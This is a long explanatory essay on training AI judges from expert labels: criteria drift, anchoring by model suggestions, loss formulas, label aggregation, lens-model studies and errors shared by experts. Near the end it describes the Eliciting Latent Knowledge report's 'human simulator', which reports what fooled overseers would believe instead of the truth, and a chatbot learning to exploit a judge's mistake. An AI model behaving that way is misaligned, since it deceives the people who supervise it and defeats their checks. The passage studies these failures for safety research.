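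Forum AI's posts on its collection methods contain no results. *Introducing NewsBench* gives the main figure it has published, 86% agreement between its finished judges and the experts' consensus, and refers readers to a white paper for the method. That single figure can't show whether the topic map, the matching or the recorded reasoning helped. To test the claim about reasoning, Forum AI could calibrate one judge on verdicts alone and another on verdicts plus reasons, then compare both with experts on new cases. When The Straits Times covered the NewsBench results in May 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson said Anthropic would welcome the chance to review the underlying data.

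### Criteria that shift during grading

Forum AI treats revision as a way of getting closer to what experts already think. Grading can also change what they think.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named the problem criteria drift. They observed nine people who build products with language models as they used a tool for writing and testing criteria. Most worked on a model that picked out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The participants marked outputs good or bad, and the tool searched for automatic checks that matched their grades.

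The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out many of them while grading. Sometimes they saw a new kind of bad output and wanted to add a criterion, and sometimes they reinterpreted one they already had. Two of them began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. One instead twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with previous grades, so those two labels reflected a standard the participant no longer held.

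A study of nine developers checking tweets is weak evidence about physicians, who already have professional standards. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, studied drift in specialists' criteria. Five dietitians and five mathematics teachers wrote criteria for three tasks in their field, first from the prompt alone and then after reading answers from three models. Lay users and language models did the same.

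The specialists gave detailed criteria before they saw any answers. Dietitians, for example, set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of fibre for a breakfast recommendation, drawing on guidelines that the prompt didn't mention. Their criteria still changed after they read the answers, and all the groups then wrote criteria about features in those answers. Experts also added criteria in response to errors, while lay users tended to respond to gaps.

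Some drift is learning. A physician may not think to write a rule about unnecessary emergency room trips until a chatbot recommends one. The proper-noun example is more worrying, because the participants relaxed a rule after seeing how often the model broke it. If physicians do this, the model's usual performance becomes part of the standard they judge it by. The two kinds of drift look the same in the labels, so a developer has to ask the physicians why they made each change.

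The clinic could have its physicians write criteria before they see any answers, and save that list. They would then grade a trial batch (one of Shankar and colleagues' participants suggested at least 20 examples), settle the wording of the criteria, and regrade the batch under the final version. Without the regrading, the training set would contain similar answers with opposite labels, and nothing in the data would show that the criteria had changed.

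### The pull of pre-filled labels

Many annotation tools show people a model's suggested label first, because correcting a label seems quicker than starting from scratch. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how these suggestions affect people's labels in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers.

In the main part of the study, workers read 200 excerpts from community discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and tagged each with whichever of 20 themes applied. Five people tagged each excerpt. One group worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the form.

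Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 chose. With suggestions, the figure was 81 to 87%, depending on the format. All five workers chose 8% of GPT-4's tags without suggestions and 38% when the tags were already highlighted. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the effect.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so the score rose because the human labels had moved toward them. A developer who had collected only the second set would have reported a much higher score for the same model.

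The findings about the discussions also changed. Unaided workers found four excerpts in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data, while workers who saw text suggestions found 19. Workers took longer with GPT-4's help, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 unaided, although the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions. Assisted workers felt more confident in their answers.

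Some of the movement may have been improvement, since people who tag long lists of themes miss things. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels attributes of speakers, such as gender, in several languages, compared its original human labels with an expert's later corrections. The labels people had given were nearly always right, but for many attributes people had missed about half the cases. The expert reviewed a set chosen for disagreements, so this overstates how much people missed in general, but it shows that a model's suggestions can catch real omissions. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent expert labels, so they can't say how many of the added tags were correct.

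They also studied crowd workers and left open whether specialists would resist the suggestions better. *ROBoto2* (2025) presents a tool in which expert annotators edit a model's assessment of whether a clinical trial's design could have biased its results. Its developers can count the experts' changes, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out the model's influence on the answers the experts left unchanged, and they did not measure it.

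An annotator model's suggestions may shape the labels that later train and test it. Agreement between the experts then rises because they all saw the same suggestion, and their agreement with the model rises for the same reason. A loop like Google's, which stops when the model agrees with the experts as much as they agree with each other, could then stop early, mostly because the experts had learned to follow the model's suggestions. Krause and Chang don't mention whether their experts saw the model's labels.

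In *WhoSaidIt*, people see the model's label only after they have recorded their own. The model's label can still help them notice something they missed, and the developers keep the answer they gave before seeing it. If a clinic wants to keep pre-filled labels because its physicians find them faster, it can leave a random share of the labels blank and compare the two groups. If physicians agree with the model more often when the labels are pre-filled, the difference would show how much the suggestions influence them.

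## Training a model to give the expert's label

Suppose the clinic's physicians have labelled 400 of the chatbot's answers and want to fine-tune a model on them. For each answer, software compares the model's prediction with the physician's label and computes a number called the loss, which is larger for worse predictions. It then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. The formula developers choose for the loss affects what the model learns when experts disagree.

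### Three formulas for the loss

For categories such as pass and fail, developers usually use cross-entropy:

loss = −ln(the probability the model gave to the expert's label)

If a physician fails an answer and the model gave "fail" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. If the model gave it only 0.1, the loss is 2.30, so the loss is highest when the model is confident and wrong. If physicians pass three quarters of the answers of a certain kind, the model gets the lowest average loss by giving "pass" a probability of 0.75 for those answers. The model can therefore learn how often experts give each label, but developers lose that information if they keep only the most probable label.

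On a five-point scale, cross-entropy ignores the order of the scores. If the expert gave a 5, it makes no difference whether the model put the remaining probability on 4 or on 1. Squared error takes distance into account:

loss = (predicted score − expert's score)²

If two physicians give the same answer a 2 and a 5, predicting 3.5 gives an average squared error of 2.25, while predicting either physician's score gives 4.5. Training with squared error therefore pulls the model toward the mean, even if neither physician thinks the answer deserves a 3.5. Cross-entropy would lead the model to put half the probability on 2 and half on 5.

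Experts can also compare two answers and choose the better one. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores by assuming that the probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(expert prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the physician chooses A and 1.31 if the physician chooses B. When the physician chooses B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. A model trained this way can rank two answers, but its scores don't show whether either one is safe to send to a patient.

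### Turning several labels into one

When several experts label the same case, developers usually combine their labels before training. A majority vote takes the most common category, and averaging takes the mean score. Both methods count every expert equally, even if one of them was careless.

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), Dawid and Skene proposed a way to weight people by reliability when nobody knows the right answers. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It uses the guess to estimate how often each person confuses one category with another, then re-estimates the true labels, giving more weight to the people who seem to make fewer errors. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

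The method measures reliability against a consensus that the same people produced, so it can give an expert less weight for being right. For example, three physicians might check ten chatbot answers and agree on eight. The other two answers tell patients to keep taking a new drug until the day of surgery. Physicians A and B pass them, while C, an anaesthetist who knows that the drug is dangerous under anaesthesia, fails them.

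If each physician is initially assumed to be right 80% of the time, and pass and fail are equally likely, the odds that a disputed answer deserves a pass are 4 × 4 × ¼, or 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the method treats "pass" as correct, A and B have made no mistakes and C has made two. If it then rates A and B at 95%, leaving some room for error, and C at 80%, the odds rise to 19 × 19 × ¼, or about 90 to 1. Weighting has raised the estimated probability of the wrong label from 80% to 99%. With C rated at 95% and A and B at 80%, the method would have narrowly favored C's label, by 19 to 16.

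### REALM

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate each person's reliability while they train the model, instead of settling the labels first. They treat every label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

P(person i gives label y) = βᵢ × P(model gives y) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

K is the number of possible labels, and βᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that the software learns for each person. A β of 1 means the person's labels follow the model's predictions, and a β of 0 means they look like random guesses. The loss is again the negative logarithm of this probability.

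Suppose there are three labels, and someone chooses one to which the model gives a probability of only 5%. If that person's β is 0.9, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 / 3, or about 0.08. If β is 0.1, the formula gives about 0.31, because a person who guesses would pick that label a third of the time. The loss is then about 35 times less sensitive to the model's prediction, so the label has much less effect on training. The method works even with one label per case, where voting is impossible, as long as developers record who gave each label.

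Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four collections of text labelled by real people. On three of them the labellers varied widely in quality, and REALM beat the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 percentage points on average. With every label kept, a mid-sized model recognised personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions with 93.5% accuracy using REALM, 91.6% using Dawid and Skene's method and 84.9% using a majority vote. On the fourth collection, which trained raters of similar quality had labelled, REALM made almost no difference. A panel of specialists may be more like those trained raters, especially since the researchers had deliberately filled their training pools with the best and worst labellers.

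The REALM paper simulated three raters, one who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time. On biomedical questions, REALM reached 60.8% accuracy, compared with 28.5% for training on the majority vote and 18.6% for Dawid and Skene's method. The other methods did worse because the two unreliable raters had shaped the consensus.

REALM can learn an outnumbered expert's labels, but the simulation made this easier than it would be at the clinic. The bad raters' mistakes were spread over two wrong answers, so the right answer was still the most common label, whereas physicians A and B made the same mistake. If the model has no information about the new drug, it will probably predict their labels better than C's and reduce C's weight. REALM also gives each person a single β for all cases, so it can't give C extra weight only on anaesthesia. And if C is stricter on principle,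 as one of the psychiatrists was about disclaimers, REALM can't distinguish that from error. Some other methods keep each expert's view separate for this reason.

### AutoEval: training on specialists' ratings

Google trained a set of models called AutoEval directly on specialists' scores while developing a system that gives sleep and fitness advice from wearable-device data. *A personal health large language model for sleep and fitness coaching* (Belyaeva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. Experts were too slow to rate every trial version, so AutoEval rated the versions first and helped choose which ones the experts should see. An earlier paper, *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model* (2024), explains how the team built AutoEval.

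The team took 50 sleep cases and 50 fitness cases, each with one response by an expert and two by models. Sleep and fitness specialists scored every section of these responses from 1 to 5 on questions such as whether it contained incorrect knowledge. The team used 38 cases per field for training, which gave 4,872 ratings for sleep and 7,138 for fitness, and kept the other 12 for validation. They then fine-tuned Gemini Pro 1.0 to produce the specialist's score followed by the rubric's description of that score.

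It trained one version on everyone's ratings, another on the ratings of the specialist whose scores varied least, and a third on the ratings of the specialist whose scores varied most. The table shows agreement with the experts as weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

| Ratings used for training | Sleep | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| All specialists | 0.35 | 0.15 |
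| Specialist with the least varied scores | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Specialist with the most varied scores | 0.39 | 0.32 |

Training on one person's ratings worked better than training on everyone's if that person used more of the scale. A model trained on the ratings of a specialist who gives nearly everything a 5 mostly learns to answer 5. The researchers report that the differences between the trained versions were not statistically significant. For fitness, though, the 95% interval for the best version's kappa is far from the intervals for the other two.

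Every trained version had a higher rank correlation than the untrained model, but two of the three fitness versions had a lower kappa. Those two put responses in a slightly better order but matched the actual scores less well. The paper's claim that every trained version beat the untrained model on every measure therefore does not hold for kappa.

The paper calls the best versions "strong proxies for expert annotation" because they agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But kappas of 0.32 and 0.39 are low, so the comparison mainly suggests that the experts didn't agree very well either. The team also used the validation cases to choose between versions, which tends to make the chosen version look better than it is, and 12 cases per field is a small test. AutoEval is good enough for discarding weak trial versions, which is what it was used for, but not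 for replacing the specialists' final ratings.

The model saved time mostly because many copies of it could run at once. A single copy took about 25 minutes to rate a sleep case, compared with 27 minutes for the main group of experts. Running a separate copy for each question reduced the time to less than half a minute.

### POLLUX: a model's labels for training, experts' for testing

POLLUX, a benchmark for AI-written Russian text, has far more expert labels, but its developers did not train on any of them. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) reports that panels of specialists in fields such as journalism, science and translation wrote 2,100 tasks and scored models' answers. The final set has 467,751 scores, each with a written reason. The work took about 24,400 hours and cost $262,000.

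The team kept these labels for testing. A second set of the same size for training would have doubled the cost, and asking the same panels to write it could have leaked the test into the training data. For training, the team used 26,000 tasks and answers generated by other models. DeepSeek-R1, a large general model, scored the answers and wrote reasons for the scores. The team trained two judges, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on the results.

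On types of task and criteria not in the training data, the larger judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.627 with the experts', compared with 0.647 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.674 for GPT-4o. The judges are therefore good evidence that a smaller model can copy a larger one, but not that it can learn from experts. They may also have copied DeepSeek-R1's tendencies, such as favoring the middle score on a scale of 0 to 2.

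POLLUX also compares two of the loss formulas. Martynov and colleagues trained one version of each judge with cross-entropy to write out its score as text, and another with squared error to predict the score as a number. They expected the second to fit the experts' averaged scores better, but its correlation was lower (for the larger judge, 0.589 compared with 0.627). One possible reason is that DeepSeek-R1 gave only whole-number scores, so the judges had no averages to learn from.

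### Fine-tuning or prompting a stronger model

Buckley and colleagues found that fine-tuning beat prompting when both used the same base model. In practice, though, developers often choose between fine-tuning a small model and prompting a much stronger one.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2026) tested how much prompts and rubrics can achieve without training. It used four sets of expert-graded material: student essays, models' replies to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' score as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

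| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rubric in a single prompt | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| Rubric split into weighted sub-criteria | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Each item checked separately | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Prompt optimised by software | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

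The experts' own rubric, unchanged, was the best method or very close to it on all four. The elaborate methods sometimes made the results much worse. Dev and colleagues suspect that the software overfitted by tuning the prompt to peculiarities of its practice examples, which models had written and graded. Checking items separately helped some smaller models, though. On the biology answers, it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155.

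The single prompt also beat Prometheus, a family of models fine-tuned for judging, whose error was 0.286 on the essays and 0.346 on the harmful requests. This is weak evidence against fine-tuning, because Dev and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to Prometheus's older and weaker base model. Prometheus is also a general-purpose judge that had not learned from these experts' scores, whereas the clinic would train on its own physicians' labels.

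The strength of the base model also mattered in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, which gave the judges reference answers along with the responses. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.758 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.506 to 0.608 for four openly available models.

Even a strong model with detailed instructions can miss what experts see. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested general models by giving them the full guidelines that specialists had used to label texts in finance, law and biomedicine. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the specialists' labels 68.7% of the time on average, but 86.5% on one legal dataset and 47% on the other. Today's models are much stronger and would probably score higher, but the gap between datasets is still a reason to test a prompted model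 separately on each kind of case.

*A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers health and wellness, recommends fine-tuning on specialist-graded data for narrow jobs such as checking summaries of medical records. It makes sense for the clinic to try the physicians' rubric with the strongest model it can use first, then fine-tune a model and keep it only if it does better on answers that neither model has seen. Even at equal accuracy, fine-tuning could be worthwhile if the smaller, fine-tuned model is cheaper or lets the clinic keep patients' messages on its own computers.

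### When the cases change

A fine-tuned judge can do well on cases like those in its training set and badly on others. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) concluded that training on a single task turned a judge into a "task-specific classifier" that had overfitted its data. Judges with different designs that were trained on the same labels agreed with each other much more than with GPT-4.

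That study is old, but newer work finds a milder form of the same problem. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct answer from pairs of one right and one wrong answer. For mathematics problems, they trained the judges on answers from older models, which solved 17 to 26% of them, and tested the judges on answers from newer models, which solved 42 to 50%. Every judge did worse on the newer models' answers.

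Judges retrained on the newer answers did consistently better on them, so unfamiliarity explains at least part of the drop in accuracy. A stronger model's mistakes may also be harder to spot, which would lower any judge's accuracy. Judges trained on newer answers did fairly well on older ones. All the judges did somewhat worse on questions not in their training data.

Singh and colleagues used questions with known answers, so the effect could be larger or smaller for medical advice. The POLLUX judges are more encouraging because they came close to DeepSeek-R1 on unfamiliar tasks and criteria. They had trained on a wide range of tasks and received the relevant criterion with every case, which probably made them less dependent on any one task. Broad training doesn't guarantee good results, though, since the scores of M-Prometheus, another fine-tuned judge, barely correlated with the experts'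 scores on the same test. If the clinic replaces its chatbot's underlying model, its physicians should label some of the new answers before they trust the old judge.

### Training on experts' reasons

Suppose a physician marks two very long answers as failing, and both leave out a warning to stop taking a blood thinner. A model trained only on the labels could learn that long answers are bad. If the physician also writes "doesn't mention stopping the blood thinner", training the model to give that reason along with the verdict pushes it to notice the omission.

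The reasons often come from another model. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, a teacher model wrote explanations, and the researchers sorted them by whether the verdict was correct. They trained some judges only on the explanations with correct verdicts. They trained others with direct preference optimization, which makes explanations with correct verdicts more likely and the rest less likely. Both methods treat an explanation with faulty reasoning as a good example if its verdict happens to be correct.

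Reasons written by experts should be better than reasons written by a model, but neither project tests this. The POLLUX specialists wrote a reason for every score, but the developers trained the judges on DeepSeek-R1's reasons. Producing reasons doesn't always help, either. When Tseng and colleagues asked four general models to think step by step before labelling, each model's average accuracy fell slightly. Those models hadn't been trained on experts' reasons, so such training might still help.

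Even if the judge's reasons sound like a physician's, it may not have used them to reach its verdicts. Training rewards it for the right kind of explanation and the right label, and it can learn to produce both without basing the label on the explanation. For example, it might fail an answer for its length and then mention the blood thinner because physicians often do.

The clinic can test this by changing one thing at a time. A physician takes an answer that the judge failed, adds the missing warning while keeping the length the same, and runs the judge again. The physician then shortens the original answer without adding the warning and runs the judge on that version. If the answer still fails after the first change but passes after the second, the judge was responding to length, regardless of the reason in its output.

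## Whether the model learns the expert's errors along with the expertise

A judge that passes this test can still be wrong if the physicians who labelled its training answers made mistakes. It learns some of those mistakes during training, but not all of them.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose each of the chatbot's answers has a true safety score, which the physician tries to give. The physician's label is then the sum of three parts:

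label = truth + systematic error + random error

A systematic error recurs whenever the physician sees the same kind of answer. A physician who doesn't know that a new drug is dangerous under anaesthesia will score every answer about it too high. Random error changes from one occasion to the next, because the physician is tired, misreads a line or has just seen a much worse answer. It averages to zero over many answers of the same kind.

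Squared error pulls a model toward the mean label for each kind of answer. Random errors cancel in that mean, but an error that is in every label cannot cancel. For a prediction f, the average loss splits in two:

average of (f − label)² = average of (f − truth − systematic error)² + average of (random error)²

There is no third term because the random errors average to zero for every kind of answer. The model's prediction doesn't affect the last term, so training can only reduce the first, which reaches zero when f equals the truth plus the systematic error. Given enough labels, the model learns the physician's average label for each kind of answer, including the systematic error.

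Suppose the physician's systematic error has a mean square of 0.3 and the random error has a mean square of 0.4. If the two are uncorrelated, the physician's mean squared error is 0.7. A model that reproduces the systematic error but not the random error, and adds 0.1 from its own errors, has a mean squared error of 0.4. It is more accurate than the physician, even though it was trained without any true scores.

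The developers can't observe this improvement if they have only the physician's labels. Against new labels from the physician, the model's error is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. A model that always gave the true score would have a higher error, 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so developers who chose the model that best matched the physician would reject it.

Random errors cancel out only if the model can't memorise them, and a large model fine-tuned on 400 labels might memorise them. Some errors that look random depend on the case. For example, if a tired physician misses more problems in long answers, the model can learn to be lenient with long answers.

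When the labels are categories, training can even make a systematic error worse. Suppose a physician wrongly passes 60% of a certain kind of dangerous answer. A model trained with cross-entropy will give "pass" a probability of about 0.6 for these answers, so if the software keeps only the most probable label, it will pass all of them. If the physician had wrongly passed only 20%, keeping the most probable label would have corrected every mistake.

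### Equations that beat the people they copied

Psychologists were testing models of expert judges decades before language models existed. In a method they called bootstrapping, they fitted an equation to a person's judgments, then used the equation in the person's place.

In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used judgments that 29 clinical psychologists had made about 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw each patient's 11 scores on a personality test, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, the patient seemed. Goldberg fitted a linear equation to each psychologist's ratings. Each equation multiplied the test scores by weights and added up the results. Goldberg used no information about the patients' actual diagnoses to fit the equations.

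The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the equations. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 equations were more accurate than the psychologist whose ratings they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the equations to only a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

Robyn Dawes reported a similar result for graduate admissions in 1971. His later review, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes the study, which followed 111 psychology students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with faculty members' later ratings of the students. An equation fitted to predict the committee's ratings from test scores, grades and the selectivity of each student's college had a correlation of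 0.25 with the same faculty ratings. Only 23 of the students had usable committee ratings, far too few to distinguish 0.19 from 0.25.

### The lens model

Researchers explain these results with the lens model equation, which separates a judge's accuracy into parts. It treats the judge as predicting an outcome from a set of cues, such as test scores:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

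- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the outcome.
- Re is how predictable the outcome is, measured by the correlation between the outcome and the best linear equation based on the cues.
- Rs is how predictable the judge is, measured by the correlation between the judgments and the linear equation that best copies them.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two equations. It is high if the judge weights the cues roughly as they deserve.
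- C is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge picks up something real that the equations miss, such as a telling combination of scores or a cue that the researchers left out.

An equation that copies the judge is perfectly consistent, so its Rs is 1, the second term of the formula is zero, and its accuracy is G × Re. If G is 0.8, Re is 0.7, Rs is 0.75 and C is 0, the judge's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.42, and the equation's is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. With the other values unchanged, the judge would be more accurate than the equation only if C were above about 0.30.

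In Goldberg's averages, the two effects nearly balanced. Inconsistency lowered the typical psychologist's correlation by about 0.07, while skill that the equation couldn't capture raised it by about 0.05. The equation had neither the inconsistency nor the extra skill, and its correlation was about 0.03 higher than the psychologist's.

The model also kept the psychologist's weights, including the bad ones. An equation fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached a correlation of 0.46, so removing only the psychologist's inconsistency missed most of the possible improvement. The lens model doesn't capture every systematic error, though. A judge who scores everything one point too low has the same correlation with the outcome as an otherwise identical judge who doesn't.

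*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model figures for 259 tasks from 78 papers. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, compared with an estimated 0.64 for the equations that copied them. G averaged 0.81, Re 0.79, Rs 0.80 and C only 0.05. These figures come from the working paper, while the published article (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the equations' accuracy from G and Re, and they point out that a real test would need new cases. Most of the tasks came from laboratory experiments, many with only two or three cues.

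The gain looks smaller for experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, excluded studies in which judges received feedback or could learn the task. Equations did better than judges on 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, by an average of 0.07. The average gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, with a 95% interval for experts of −0.07 to 0.10. The clinic's physicians are experts, so 0.03 is the better guide, although it too comes from linear equations.

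### How much expertise the equations captured

Dawes first thought that an equation worked by extracting a judge's valid principles from inconsistent behaviour. A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Dawes withdrew that explanation, writing "I was wrong". An assistant had built equations with random weights, making sure only that each cue counted in the right direction. Equations with the judges' weights should have done clearly better than these if the judges' weights contained much expertise, but they did not.

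The table shows how closely five sets of judgments correlate with the true outcome. The figures for random weights are averages over 10,000 equations, and the last column is for equations fitted to known outcomes and tested on other cases.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
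| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon faculty's later ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did better than the copies of the judges on three tasks and worse on two. Equal weights beat the copies on all five. Most of the gain over human judges therefore came from applying any sensible rule consistently, and the judges' own weights added little. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, found the same pattern in hiring. Psychologists rated 847 candidates for management jobs on seven qualities and then gave each an overall rating. Combining the seven ratings using the same random weights for every candidate reliably predicted later job performance better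 than the overall ratings did.

The psychologists' expertise still mattered, because they had supplied the seven ratings. Dawes argues that experts are much better at choosing and recording the relevant information than at combining it. In one of his examples, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and rated the overall severity. The severity ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but an equation based on the recorded features predicted survival.

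Random weights wouldn't work directly on the chatbot's answers, because someone first has to notice that an answer leaves out a warning, and that is most of the job. But the studies give the clinic a reason to collect separate labels for accuracy, completeness and safety, then test whether combining them with a fixed rule works better than using a physician's overall score.

### When the expert knows something the model doesn't

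Suppose two patients ask whether to stop taking aspirin before surgery and get the same reply. A physician who reads their charts passes the first reply but fails the second because the second patient has a heart stent. A model that sees only the messages cannot predict this difference. During training, the physician's valid reason has the same effect as random error, and the model learns the average of the two labels.

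Karelaia and Hogarth found signs of this. C was 0.13 on tasks where judges had to find or interpret the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 where they received the cues as numbers, which suggests that the judges were using information the researchers hadn't included. The equations' advantage was also smaller on tasks where judges had to find or interpret the cues. C was 0.17 on tasks with expert judges and 0.03 on tasks with novices.

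A copy can also fail because it has the wrong form. Dawes describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 companies would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and the equations that copied them were right 72% of the time. But some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. After Goldberg rescaled the ratios and refitted the equations, 72% of the equations beat the officers they copied.

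A language model can learn exceptions and combinations that a linear equation can't, so it should capture more of an expert's skill but can also copy more complicated mistakes. Giving the model the patient's chart would help it learn why the physician treated the two aspirin answers differently, but the model could also learn any mistake the physician makes about patients with stents.

### What a panel's average leaves in

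Averaging several experts removes mistakes that only some of them make. Suppose the physician's systematic error of 0.3 consists of 0.1 that every physician at the clinic shares and 0.2 that is personal. If three physicians have personal and random errors of the same size, and these are unrelated, the mean squared error of their average is:

0.1 + 0.2 / 3 + 0.4 / 3 = 0.3

One physician has an error of 0.7. A model trained on enough of the panel's labels also averages out the remaining random error, which lowers the total to about 0.17 plus any errors the model adds. The physicians don't all have to label every answer, because training with squared error still moves the model toward the panel's average if the clinic assigns answers to them at random. Adding more physicians to the panel doesn't reduce the shared error of 0.1.

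In Goldberg's data, the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical psychologist or the typical equation. Copying that average with a model lowered the correlation to 0.33. Averaging had already removed much of the psychologists' inconsistency, so the model had less of it left to remove and still lost the skill it couldn't capture.

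The average of the 29 psychologists was much more consistent than a typical psychologist (Rs rose from 0.77 to 0.89), but its weights were hardly better (G rose only from 0.68 to 0.72). Averaging should have mostly cancelled personal errors in the weights, so the psychologists probably shared many misconceptions about which scores mattered. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning from the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that a simulation of several judges will reproduce the misconceptions they have in common.

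The clinic's physicians could all make the same error because they had the same training, followed an outdated guideline or faced a risk that nobody has heard of yet. Disagreement like the psychiatrists' is visible in the labels, but an error that everyone makes looks like consensus, and an audit by the same physicians would miss it too.

### Predicting the expert or reporting the truth

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, distinguishes a model that reports what is true from one that predicts what a person would say. Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief might tamper with the cameras so that the diamond still appears to be there. A person watching the footage would then think the diamond was safe, while the system's internal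 calculations could contain the information that it was gone.

The researchers want to train a "reporter" that uses this internal information to answer questions about the vault. People can supply the right answers for situations they understand, but at least two kinds of reporter would match those answers perfectly. A direct translator answers from the system's information about the diamond. A human simulator gives the answer that a person watching the footage would believe. The two reporters differ only when the footage would fool people, which is also when people can't supply the right label.

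Something similar could happen to the clinic's judge. Suppose its base model learned from medical papers that the new drug is dangerous under anaesthesia, but none of the clinic's physicians know this, and they pass every answer that tells patients to keep taking it. The judge gets a lower loss on those answers if it predicts the physicians' labels than if it reports the danger, so training pushes it away from the truth, and more labels from the same physicians push it further. A chatbot trained on the judge's scores could then learn to exploit the mistake.

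The labels alone can't reveal a systematic error. If the physicians' average score for a kind of answer is 4 out of 5, the true score might be 4 with no systematic error, or 2 with a systematic error of 2. The labels are identical in both cases, so a training method that uses only the labels can't distinguish between them.

Christiano and colleagues considered ways to favour the direct translator, such as penalising reporters that need more computation, but for each one they could describe a situation in which it might fail. They were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, so their report isn't evidence that current annotator models usually behave like human simulators. The distinction usually makes no practical difference, because experts are right about most of the cases they label. On some questions of tone or editorial judgment, there may be no truth apart from what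 qualified people think, but whether a drug is dangerous under anaesthesia doesn't depend on what experts believe.

### Evidence from outside the labels

Outcomes can reveal a mistake that every expert makes. Suppose the physicians approved the chatbot's answers to 200 patients who asked about the new drug, and 12 of those patients had their operations postponed because they had taken it. Of 200 patients who asked about an older drug, only two had operations postponed for the same reason. The physicians would then have reason to recheck the answers about the new drug, though the figures wouldn't show which ones were wrong.

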